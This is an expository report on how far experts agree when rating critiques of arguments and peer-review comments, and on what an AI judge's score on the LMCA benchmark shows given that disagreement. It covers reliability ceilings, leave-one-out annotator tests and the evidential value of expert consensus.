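The raters also scored each counterexample's importance, from 1 for a trivial edge case to 5 for one that reveals a fundamental flaw. The correlation between pairs of raters ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Whether Claude Opus 4.5 or another person agrees better with an expert depends on the statistic used. Opus gave the same verdict as an individual human on 64 per cent of items, slightly less often than two humans agreed with each other. But its kappas with the five raters, which correct for chance agreement, ranged from 0.23 to 0.46 and averaged 0.33, higher than the human average. This is because Opus accepted far more counterexamples than the humans did, so fewer matches would be expected by chance.

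We can't conclude from these kappas that philosophers agree less than LMCA's raters, because a yes-or-no verdict turns small differences into complete disagreement. Two raters who gave 0.45 and 0.55 on LMCA's scale would be close together, but they would count as opposed if they had to accept or reject. LMCA's raters also had a rubric several pages long and a lot of practice using it. The two results are perhaps best read as the same sort of judgement measured on a coarse scale and a fine one.

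### Scientists judging single critiques

Peer review provides a much larger sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual critiques from human-written and model-written reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently rated the same critiques, so 908 critiques were rated twice. The scientists came from 25 institutions and had written guidelines but no training session. They first decided whether a critique was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance on three levels. If it was at least marginally significant, they then decided whether it came with enough evidence.

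Pairs of scientists agreed about correctness on 85.8 per cent of critiques, about significance on 59.9 per cent and about evidence on 88.0 per cent. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12. Because the scientists judged about 89 per cent of these critiques correct, two of them would agree about correctness 80 per cent of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance.

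Kim and colleagues prefer another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which gives a low estimate of chance agreement when nearly all verdicts are the same. For correctness, that estimate is about 20 per cent. AC1 is 0.82 for correctness, 0.44 for significance and 0.86 for evidence, and the researchers describe agreement on correctness and evidence as almost perfect.

The high overall agreement here is weak evidence that experts can identify bad critiques, because it mostly reflects scientists' approval of most critiques. Both scientists rated 743 of the 908 critiques correct. According to the published percentages, they both rated 36 incorrect and split on the other 129. So of the 165 critiques that at least one scientist thought wrong, both thought wrong only 36, or 22 per cent. This gives an author little reason to think that a second expert would confirm the first one's dismissal.

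The scientists agreed more about which critiques were bad when a model had written them. Of the 67 model-written critiques that at least one scientist rejected, both rejected 25, compared with 11 of 98 for human-written critiques. Models had to state a main point and quote evidence for it, while human reviewers wrote however they liked, so the models' claims may have been easier to identify. Models may also make more obvious mistakes. The study can't separate these explanations, but it suggests that disagreement about human-written critiques is a poor guide to disagreement about model-written ones.

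These scientists disagreed most about significance, which data do least to settle. In that respect their task resembles rating conceptual critiques, where experts also have to decide how much a true observation matters. So although scientists can often check a critique against the manuscript's data or code, their level of agreement isn't necessarily an upper limit for philosophers.

### Panels that were chosen for agreement

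Some research on argument quality selects raters or ratings for agreement, which makes its figures hard to use as evidence of how far experts agree. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) compared models with an earlier panel of three experts, who had rated 320 short arguments on 15 dimensions such as clarity and relevance. The panel's organisers had picked the three from seven candidates by how well they agreed in a pilot. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues also recruited 108 students, and when more than three had rated an argument, they kept the three ratings that agreed best.

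Leaving out experts who interpret a criterion unusually is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, but it removes some of the disagreement before anyone measures it. If the organisers leave out two of seven experts because they interpret "relevance" unusually, the other five will agree more, but readers will learn less about how far experts in general agree.

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a larger collection of 13,952 comparisons in which crowdworkers, rather than experts, chose the better of two arguments. The best model reached a kappa of 0.493 with their choices. Only one person judged each pair, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first more or less than the model did.

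### Are bad critiques easier to agree on?

In Drucker and Mahowald's study, if one rater rejected a counterexample, another rejected it about 76 per cent of the time. If one accepted it, another accepted it only about 49 per cent of the time. The peer review figures point the other way. When one scientist called a critique correct, the other did so too in 92 per cent of cases, against 36 per cent when one called it incorrect. (All four percentages follow from the published totals.)

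In both studies, raters agreed more often about the more common verdict, which was rejection among the philosophers and approval among the scientists. After correcting for chance, agreement is essentially the same for acceptances and rejections, so yes-or-no verdicts can't show which are easier to agree on.

In their discussions, the LMCA raters had the impression that differences near the ends of the strength scale were easier to explain than differences in the middle. This suggests that experts agree most about critiques that fail or succeed completely, though it was not measured separately. It fits the critiques about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, where three experts gave nearly identical scores at both extremes. But experts can also agree about a middling critique. One critique of approval voting argues that the system still makes voters think tactically. In its example, Alice likes candidates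 A and B almost equally and hates C, but she should vote only for A if she is confident that C will lose and fears that B will beat A. Four raters gave this critique overall scores between 0.27 and 0.35, even though their strength scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.94.

LMCA contains many poor critiques, and the average overall score is only a little above 0.3. If experts agree more easily about very poor critiques, agreement across the whole dataset will be higher than agreement on the better ones. A panel that rated only good attempts by a strong critic might well agree less.

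### Are single points easier than overall verdicts?

Experts often disagree about whole papers, but the available figures don't show that they agree more about individual critiques. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The scientists agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether a single critique was correct, but the two percentages aren't comparable, because the scientists judged nearly every critique correct while the committees were choosing a minority of papers to accept. The scientists' kappa of 0.28 is also no better than the philosophers'.

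Narrower questions can make agreement worse. *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) describes two experts who rated the quality of 30 peer reviews. Their alpha was 0.46 for overall quality but averaged 0.18 over 12 aspects of quality. Apparently, two people can roughly agree on which reviews are good while disagreeing about what makes them good. The researchers responded to the low agreement by writing new guidelines with six dimensions and training a third rater. Agreement was then strong on a review's stance, objectivity and readability, though they measured it with a different statistic.

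In LMCA's approval voting case, two raters gave a critique the same overall rating, 0.35, but scored its centrality and strength differently. One gave centrality 0.34 and strength 0.94, while the other gave 0.50 and 0.67.

Experts can disagree even about a question that sounds purely factual. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) asked experts whether a text stated a given claim, not whether the claim was good. Their alpha was 0.53, below the minimum of 0.80 the researchers had set in advance. Two experts had an average kappa of 0.48 with each other, while two model judges had kappas of 0.59 and 0.55 with the experts. The researchers attribute this partly to the experts' disagreement with each other, and do not claim that the models were better judges. If experts can disagree about whether a text makes a claim, some of their disagreement about critiques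 will arise before they consider whether the critique is right.

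## What does a model's score against disagreeing experts show?

When experts disagree about a critique, no model can match all of them, so a score below 100 doesn't by itself show that a model judged badly. The meaning of a score depends on what counts as an error and on how well a perfect judge or another expert would have scored.

### Three ways to score a judge

Cooper and colleagues introduced two scores with the first edition of LMCA. One, the weighted pairwise ranking error, compares critiques of the same position and uses only their overall ratings. Suppose the expert gives one critique 0.45 and another 0.43. A model that puts them in the same order has an error of 0, whatever numbers it gives them. If it reverses the order, its error is 0.02, the gap between the expert's ratings, and if it rates them equally, its error is half that. If the expert's ratings were 0.9 and 0.1, the error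 for reversing the order would be 0.8. Weighting errors by the gap is sensible because a gap of 0.02 may be mostly noise. The researchers average the errors over all the pairs for a position, and then over positions.

The researchers used the custom weighted loss as the distance in their rating test. For the bad critique of the argument about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, Cooper gave 0 for strength, correctness and overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave 0.9, 1 and 0.9. They agreed on everything else. The overall rating, with a weight of a half, contributes 0.45 to the loss. The product of centrality and strength, with a weight of a fifth, contributes 0.18, and correctness, with a weight of a tenth, contributes 0.10, so the loss is 0.73. This is a very poor result, but the ranking error would still be 0 if Opus 4 had given the good critique 0.95, because the two critiques would be in the right order.

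The results from 2025 show how much the choice of score matters. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Weighted pairwise ranking error | Custom weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 | 0.319 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.152 | 0.312 |

GPT-5 nano, a small model, was only slightly better at ordering critiques than random ratings, which have a ranking error of 0.173. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at ordering them, but GPT-5 nano still had a slightly lower custom loss. Most critiques in LMCA are poor, so a model can do fairly well on the custom loss just by being about as harsh as the experts. Mean squared error, another common measure, has the same weakness. On that measure, only a few of the leading models in 2025 beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating.

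The LMCA score published since August 2026 avoids this problem. According to Epoch AI, it is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no such relationship. If a model added 0.2 to all its ratings, its score would not change.

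That is convenient for comparing models, but a high score doesn't show whether a rating of 0.9 from the model means the same as a 0.9 from an expert. This matters to anyone who wants to know whether a new critique is devastating, and not merely better than most. The correlation also pools critiques of different positions, so a model could raise its score by recognising the researchers' own writing style even if it were poor at ranking critiques of the same position.

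### What a ceiling of 85 implies

Cooper and colleagues expect a model giving the best possible ratings to score about 85, because human ratings are noisy. The reasoning behind such a ceiling comes from classical test theory, an account of measurement from the early twentieth century. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, applies this theory to AI evaluation.

The theory treats each rating X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. The true score is the rating that the critique would get on average if the measurement could be repeated indefinitely, and the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score. The variance of the ratings is then the variance of T plus the variance of E, and reliability is the share that comes from T:

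reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Now imagine a perfect judge that always gives T. Its correlation with the ratings is the covariance of T and X divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since E is unrelated to T, the covariance is just Var(T), so

correlation = Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √reliability

A ceiling of 0.85 implies a reliability of 0.85 squared, or about 0.72, so about 28 per cent of the variance in ratings is noise. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the random error in a rating would typically be about 0.16 (0.3 times the square root of 0.28). Even a perfect judge would often differ from the dataset's rating by that much.

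The 0.85 ceiling is hard to check. The researchers say in their announcement that they estimated it from agreement between experts, and Epoch AI connects it to the roughly 50 critiques that four to six people rated, but neither account includes the calculation. If 0.85 were the correlation between two experts' ratings, it would already be the reliability, and the ceiling would be its square root, about 0.92. The estimate also depends on whether the researchers used ratings from before or after discussion. The raters agreed more after discussion, but most LMCA critiques have a single rating that nobody discussed, so an estimate from the revised ratings would probably be too high. Either way, 52 critiques of 19 positions are a small sample for estimating a correlation.

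The true score is the average opinion of raters of this kind, not a measure of soundness, so the perfect judge has whatever biases those raters share.

Because most of the ratings are Cooper's, a model could even score above 85 by learning her habits, without being a better judge. If she is consistently stricter than her colleagues about one kind of argument, that strictness is an error relative to the panel's judgment, but a model that had seen enough of her ratings could learn to predict it.

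### What more raters can and can't fix

Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable because their random errors partly cancel out. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of K ratings, as long as the errors are independent:

reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

When r is 0.72, the average of two raters has a reliability of 1.44 / 1.72, or 0.84, and the average of four has a reliability of 0.91. Averaging helps more when individual ratings are less reliable. The philosophers who judged Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples had an average kappa of 0.27. If we treat that as the reliability of one philosopher's verdict, a perfect judge's correlation with a single philosopher would be about 0.52. The average of all five would have a reliability of 0.65, and the perfect judge's correlation with it would be 0.81.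 A model that scored 0.5 in such a study might therefore be excellent if one philosopher rated each item, but mediocre if five did.

Averaging does nothing about an error that all the raters share. To see how much this can matter, suppose that half of the variation in ratings comes from soundness, 22 per cent from a common taste for vivid stories that has nothing to do with soundness, and 28 per cent from random error. The reliability of one rating is again 0.72, because the formula counts the shared taste as part of the true score. The table compares a judge that always knows what the panel thinks on average with a judge that always knows how sound a critique is. (The proportions are invented.)

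| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation for a judge that predicts the panel | Correlation for a judge that tracks soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

With more raters, the first judge's score approaches 1, but the second's cannot exceed 0.83. The second judge understands the arguments better but scores lower however many raters there are, and this cannot be detected from the high reliability. Stanford AIMS Lab similarly notes that two model judges can agree very well because both favour whichever answer comes first.

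### The latest scores

On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, 73.6 plus or minus 2.1. LMCA makes up only 60 per cent of the index, and ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20 per cent each. ACCoRD checks whether a model's stated beliefs are consistent, for instance whether it ever rates A and B together as more likely than A alone. DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. Cooper and colleagues put the ceiling for the index at about 91, which is what a model would score with 85 on LMCA and 100 on the other two tests.

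The researchers plot the LMCA scores on a chart but don't list them. A minimum for Opus 5 can be worked out from its index score of 73.6. Perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench would contribute only 40 points, so LMCA must have contributed at least 33.6 of a possible 60, which means Opus 5 scored at least 56 on LMCA. The researchers say that the best LMCA scores are still well below 85, and roughly estimate that models will start to reach the ceiling around August 2027.

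*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a ranking error of 0.050 for Claude Opus 4.8 when it reasons before answering and 0.065 when it doesn't. These figures come from a small evaluation on other critiques, so we can't compare them directly with GPT-5's 0.080, but they suggest that reasoning has become more useful. In 2025, reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error only from 0.090 to 0.086, and Claude Sonnet 4 did worse when it reasoned. Cooper and colleagues guessed that companies were training models to reason mainly about mathematics and programming, and that the skill didn't carry over to philosophy.

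Other researchers have begun to use LMCA to check for side effects. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma models to avoid gambling with resources, and found that the models' conceptual reasoning was largely unchanged. The ceiling matters less here because the researchers compared each model before and after the training.

### Is a model nearly as good as an expert?

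In 2025, Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance. But the rating test overstates the experts' performance, because the standard was an average that included each expert's own final ratings but not GPT-5's.

The four raters gave the critique about the person born without legs, for example, overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper's 0.35 is 0.28 below the average of all four scores but 0.38 below the average of the other three. With four raters, including a rater's own score in the average always reduces their distance from it by a quarter.

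If everyone's errors are independent and equally large, a model exactly as accurate as the raters would still be further from their average than a typical rater, because the average includes each rater's own scores. It would be 29 per cent further from an average of four people and 18 per cent further from an average of six. In the test, GPT-5 was 33 per cent further from the final average than the furthest human had been before discussion, and more than twice as far as the nearest. Including raters' own scores has less effect for people who later changed their ratings a lot. It could account for much of the gap between GPT-5 and the furthest human, but it can't account for the gap to the nearest.

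A leave-one-out comparison would remove this advantage. The researchers would average everyone's ratings except Cooper's, see whether Cooper or the model was closer to that average, and repeat this for each rater. They should use the ratings from before the discussion, because Cooper may have persuaded the others to move towards her during it, while the model took no part and could not persuade anyone. First ratings contain more careless mistakes, but these make the standard noisier for the model and the human alike.

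The comparison on the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated doesn't have this problem, because it scores both Oesterheld and GPT-5 against Cooper's first ratings alone. GPT-5's loss was still about 50% higher than Oesterheld's (0.208 versus 0.139). Part of the difference may be because Oesterheld and Cooper built the dataset together and had discussed many critiques, whereas GPT-5 had a simple prompt without examples of their ratings. An outside philosopher given the same prompt would be a fairer comparison, and might well have done worse than Oesterheld.

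The current score's ceiling of 85 is higher than the score an expert would be expected to get. Under the classical model, two experts' ratings have only the true score in common, so the correlation between them equals the reliability, 0.72. If Cooper had rated every critique alone, a colleague of equal ability would score about 72 against her. A model with an LMCA score of 75 would then agree with Cooper better than the colleague would, despite being ten points below the ceiling. It is unclear whether Opus 5 has reached the colleague's level, because its score of 73.6 is for the whole index. To settle the question, the researchers would need to publish a human's LMCA score alongside the models' scores, calculated in the same way.

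### Could the model replace one of the raters?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out idea into a formal test. It requires at least three human raters and usually between 50 and 100 items. The researcher leaves out one rater and checks, item by item, whether the model or that rater is closer to the remaining raters. A statistical test compares how often the model did at least as well as the rater with how often the rater did at least as well as the model, with an allowance in the model's favour because human ratings cost more. The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for the number of tests, and accepts the model as a replacement if it passes against at least half of the raters.

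Calderon and colleagues set the allowance at 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model is closer on 45 per cent of items and the expert on 55 per cent, with no ties. The expert's lead is 0.1, which is less than the allowance, so the model can still pass if there are enough items. Passing means that using the model is an acceptable trade-off, which is a weaker claim than that the model is as good as the expert.

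Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets. No model passed on the tenth, where experts compared two conversations with chatbots, a task closer to rating critiques than most of the others. But the models are from 2024 or earlier, so this failure is only weak evidence about current ones. Models also tend to fail when the human raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell whether the model or a given human is closer to the other raters.

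A model can beat experts on this test with a rating that none of them thought right. Suppose a model gives the legless-person critique 0.50. The test compares the model with each expert in turn, to see which is closer to the other three experts' ratings. The model beats Cooper, who gave 0.35, and Oesterheld, who gave 0.78, but loses narrowly to Kastner and Nguyen, who both gave 0.70. At 0.63, the average of all four ratings, it would have beaten everyone. Calderon and colleagues prove that for numerical ratings, the optimal judge returns the average of the human ratings. They define a good judge by its closeness to the group, so a judge that was right when the whole group was wrong would fail.

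LMCA's 52 shared critiques would just about be enough for this test. The number of people who rated each critique varied, so a later version of the test, described by Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) in *AltRA-Test*, suits them better because it doesn't need the same people to rate every item. This version repeatedly draws a sample of items with at least three ratings each, swaps one human rating per item for the model's, and recalculates the panel's agreement. The model passes if the researcher can be confident that the swap increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35 per cent of the combinations, or 47 per cent with the best prompt for each.

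They found that about 100 items are often enough, roughly twice as many as LMCA's shared set contains. Most of the other LMCA critiques have only one rating, so neither test could use them. A model that makes the same mistakes as the raters also passes both tests more easily, because repeating a mistake the raters share keeps it in agreement with them.

### When more than one rating is defensible

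Averages and leave-one-out tests assume that each critique has one correct rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that this is often false, because several ratings can be reasonable when instructions are ambiguous or raters disagree on principle.

Ratings of the same item can differ for three reasons. Raters may interpret the task differently, make careless mistakes, or consider two answers reasonable but have to choose one. For example, two raters may both think a comment could fairly count as either toxic or harmless. If one tends to choose "toxic" in such cases and the other "harmless", the data will show a disagreement even though they agree about the comment. A model that resolves such cases as the human raters do will then look like a better judge than one that resolves them the other way.

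Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this with five commercial models that classified comments as toxic or not. The model that looked best under the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they would have chosen by allowing for several reasonable answers.

LMCA's raters could do something similar by giving a range instead of a number. For the legless-person critique, Oesterheld might accept anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and Cooper anything from 0.2 to 0.5. A model that gave 0.35 or 0.78 would then match one rater's view. The present score's target is the average, 0.63, which represents someone who half shares the intuition, and possibly no rater holds that view. If the raters disagree because a position has two readings, they could instead rate the critique once for each reading, and the researchers could ask the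 model to do the same.

This approach can also be too generous. In the case of the promise to the dying sister, if Costa was right about the abandoned child, Adeyemi's 0.8 was a mistake, not a reasonable alternative to Costa's 0.1. Adeyemi could have sincerely given a range from 0.7 to 0.9 and still been mistaken. Ranges show how much disagreement raters think is reasonable, but a rater who has missed an objection won't include the rating it would justify.

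### Training a model to agree

A model can also be trained directly on the expert ratings, as *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes for Qwen 3.6-27B. The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9, without any written reasoning. They used the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave to each, rather than the digit it chose. Training then shifted those probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalised near misses less than large errors. They repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test sets.

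The trained model had a lower ranking error than the original on all five test sets. It closed about half of the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. For one division, the researchers also tried longer training:

| Test language | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

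The error in English fell by about a third after three passes and by about half after twelve, although the longer run trained on only 262 critiques instead of 343. The improvement in Mandarin is reassuring after the mixed results from the shorter run.

These results show that the expert ratings aren't just noise, because memorising noise wouldn't help a model with new critiques. The researchers conclude that models already have more ability to judge arguments than ordinary prompting brings out, since a few hundred examples were enough. But a few hundred examples might also be enough to teach a model how Cooper applies the rubric, for instance that a critique gets little credit for a point that is already "priced in". Either would produce rapid improvement on Cooper's other ratings. This also makes the comparison with Opus 4.8 uneven, because Opus had no such training.

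Most of the improvement was on poor critiques, especially the model-written ones that the original model had often overrated. Uniformly lower scores can't explain the drop in ranking error, because ranking error depends only on the order of critiques of the same position. Lower scores for model-written critiques in particular could explain part of it, because many of the comparisons may be between a good human critique and a bad model-written one. The test on reworded critiques can't rule this out.

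The researchers could check this by calculating the error only for pairs in which a model wrote both critiques. Authorship would then be no help, so any improvement would have to come from something else about the critiques. To test whether the model had merely learned Cooper's standards, they could ask an outside philosopher, who had no part in writing the rubric or rating the training data, to rate some of the test critiques. If training had also brought the model's ratings closer to that philosopher's, Cooper's personal habits would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.

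## When is agreement among experts evidence that a critique is sound?

Most people will trust a critique more if three experts accepted it than if only one did. Whether they should depends on how often the experts are right and whether they tend to be wrong about the same critiques.

### Three experts and one premise

Suppose a critique has an even chance of being sound, and three experts each decide whether to accept it. Each expert is right 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the critique is sound, and their mistakes are independent, so one expert's mistake about a critique doesn't make another's more likely. If the critique is sound, all three accept it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.343. If it is unsound, all three accept it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. So

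P(sound, given that all three accept) = 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

One expert's approval would have raised the probability only to 70 per cent.

Suppose instead that all three judge the critique by the same premise, which they learned as students and which gives the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. They will then always agree, and the probability that they are right stays at 70 per cent. The LMCA critique about choosing a deaf embryo could produce this kind of agreement. Three philosophers who assume its premise, that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone in particular, will probably all accept the critique. Blind rating would stop them from copying one another, but they would still share the premise.

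Most panels are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the three experts follow the shared premise on some proportion of critiques and judge the rest independently:

| Critiques judged by the shared premise | Chance that a unanimously accepted critique is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 20% | 84% |
| 50% | 76% |
| All | 70% |

Even a little reliance on a shared premise makes unanimity much weaker evidence that a critique is sound. Experts who follow the same premise are always unanimous, whereas independent experts are unanimous only 37 per cent of the time, so a disproportionate number of unanimous verdicts come from the shared premise.

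The probability that a critique is sound before experts review it also matters. Philosophers accepted only 32 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's counterexamples. If 32 per cent of critiques are sound, a critique that three independent experts approve is 86 per cent likely to be sound, but only 52 per cent likely if the three share a premise. No one can measure the experts' accuracy without an answer key. If some kind of critique misleads them so that they are right only 40 per cent of the time, unanimous approval by three independent experts lowers the probability that the critique is sound from 50 per cent to 23 per cent.

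### When another expert adds nothing

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* lists the five kinds of evidence he suggests using: which expert argues better, whether other experts agree with them, how people qualified to assess experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

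Goldman thinks a layperson shouldn't rely only on how many experts agree. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, true or false, their opinions add no evidence to his. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a critique only if, given what the first expert said, the second would still be more likely to accept a sound critique than an unsound one.

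This condition is weaker than full independence. Suppose Costa, one of the three philosophers who rated the critique about the dying sister, has a student who reviews the critiques she accepts. The student accepts all the sound ones and rejects a third of the unsound ones. The student nearly always agrees with Costa, but if Costa's approval makes a critique 70 per cent likely to be sound, the student's approval raises that to 78 per cent.

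*No Trespassing* objects that Goldman's criteria can't help laypeople in the way he hopes, because applying them usefully requires judgements that laypeople can't make. The objection has some force here. Finding out whether three philosophers accepted a critique for separate reasons requires following those reasons, and a person who can do that can probably judge the critique. But laypeople can still see some warning signs. For example, anyone can see that most of LMCA's second ratings come from Cooper's co-authors, although this doesn't show how far their errors overlap.

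### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

In some fields, experts' opinions overlap a great deal. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between experts in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, although they note that agreement differs a lot from one field to another. They also give a formula, due to Clemen and Winkler, for the number of independent experts who would be as informative as J experts with a correlation of ρ between them:

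equivalent number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

In one of their examples, 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages the magazine would sell in a year, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. By the formula, the 13 were equivalent to about 1.6 independent experts, and adding more similar colleagues could not have raised that number above 1.7. LMCA's ceiling of 85 implies a correlation of about 0.72 between two raters, so four raters would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones.

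These figures measure how much a panel adds to one of its members, not how good the members are. Two perfect judges would give identical ratings, so the second would add nothing to the first. Experts' opinions can be highly correlated because they know the answer or because they make the same mistakes, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

Broomell and Budescu model each expert as weighing a set of cues, such as the results of several medical tests, and then adding some random error. They find that agreement depends especially on how strongly the cues correlate with each other. If patients who do badly on one test usually do badly on the others, two doctors who trust different tests will still agree. The same could happen with critiques. If critiques with vivid examples also tend to be fluent, a rater impressed by examples and one impressed by fluency will give similar ratings,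 and it will look as if two different approaches had led to the same conclusion.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) analysed 40 panels of at least ten experts each, who had given best estimates and 90 per cent ranges for 586 quantities whose true values were known or later became known. Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. When experts' best estimates tended to err in the same direction, their stated uncertainty was less accurate, but the panel's average estimate had a smaller percentage error.

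Cooke also found that experts who agreed with their colleagues tended to be more accurate than those who disagreed when the panel as a whole was accurate, but that the experts who disagreed did better when it was inaccurate. So agreement with the group is a good sign only if the group is mostly right. Estimating a quantity is different from judging an argument, but there is no obvious reason why agreement should be a better guide for critiques, where nobody can find out afterwards whether the panel was accurate.

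### Does expertise require agreement?

The psychologist Hillel Einhorn argued in 1974 that agreement is necessary for expertise. If two doctors examine the same slides and reach different diagnoses, at least one is wrong, so people who regularly disagree can't all be experts. But *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, a study of how chemists choose promising compounds, notes that agreement ranges from low among stockbrokers to high among weather forecasters. According to the psychologist James Shanteau, this variation may depend partly on features of the problem, such as how predictable it is. On that view, disagreement may reflect a difficult subject rather than a lack of skill.

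Even if Einhorn was right, agreement would be only a necessary condition. In "The vice of consensus and the virtue of consistency", David Weiss and Shanteau object that a whole group can agree on a poor answer. They propose judging each expert separately by two abilities that any good judge needs, which are to respond differently to different cases and to respond in the same way when the same case comes up again. They combine these in a ratio:

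ratio = variation between cases / variation between repeated judgements of the same case

Suppose Costa and Brandt each rate four critiques, and then rate them again months later without looking at their earlier ratings.

| Critique | Costa, first and second rating | Brandt, first and second rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.4 |
| B | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.6 |
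| D | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.5, 0.4 |

Costa and Brandt are equally consistent, since their second rating of a critique always differs from the first by 0.1. For both of them, the variation between repeated ratings, measured as a mean square, is 0.005. The variation between critiques is about 0.227 for Costa and 0.005 for Brandt. Dividing the variation between critiques by the variation between repeated ratings gives about 45 for Costa and 1 for Brandt, and random numbers would also give roughly 1. Brandt is consistent only because he gives nearly every critique a middling score.

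The ratio requires neither an answer key nor a second expert, which makes it attractive for conceptual questions. But a high ratio doesn't show that a judge is responding to the right thing. If Adeyemi gives every critique with a moving story 0.9 and every other critique 0.1, and repeats those scores when she sees the critiques again, her ratio will be very high. Weiss and Shanteau accept that this can happen, and they treat a high ratio as necessary for good judgement but not sufficient.

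An expert's consistency is also hard to measure in practice, because people remember arguments. An expert who recalls giving the critique about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs a 0 will probably give it 0 again without rereading it. Cooper double-checked most of her ratings in LMCA's rating test, but she did so to correct them, so the changes don't measure how well she would have repeated them unprompted.

Where correct answers exist, agreement has tracked accuracy better than the ratio has. When 20 students added and multiplied numbers in their heads, their ranking by accuracy correlated at 0.70 with their ranking by closeness to the group's average answers, and at 0.46 with their ranking by the ratio. When 12 experienced golfers putted towards a target, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.68. Most participants could do these tasks reasonably well, so the group's average was usually close to the right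 answer. The ratio is more useful when the average may be far from the right answer, but it can only identify judges who are inconsistent or who fail to discriminate.

### How good are philosophers' judgements?

The PhilPapers surveys show how much philosophers disagree about conclusions. David Bourget and David Chalmers ran them in 2009 and 2020, and about 1,800 philosophers took part in the second. One question was about Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor who is almost never wrong has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In 2020, 39 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes and 31 per cent towards taking one. The main ethical theories,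 consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, each attracted between 30 and 40 per cent.

At most one answer to Newcomb's problem can be right, so at most about 56 per cent of the philosophers who chose a side in the survey were right, despite having half a century of arguments to consider. If experts were right about critiques only 56 per cent of the time, unanimous approval by three independent experts would raise the probability that a critique is sound from 50 per cent to just 67 per cent. Philosophers may judge arguments better than conclusions, as Cooper and colleagues believe, but the survey can't show how much better.

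In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether the order in which people read moral scenarios affects their judgements. They gave the scenarios to more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and to people outside universities. Some were versions of the trolley problem, including one in which a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, and another in which the bystander pushes someone into its path. The order shouldn't affect whether either act is wrong, but it changed verdicts by a similar amount in all three groups. It also changed how many philosophers afterwards endorsed general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which treats harm used as a means as worse than harm that is only a side effect.

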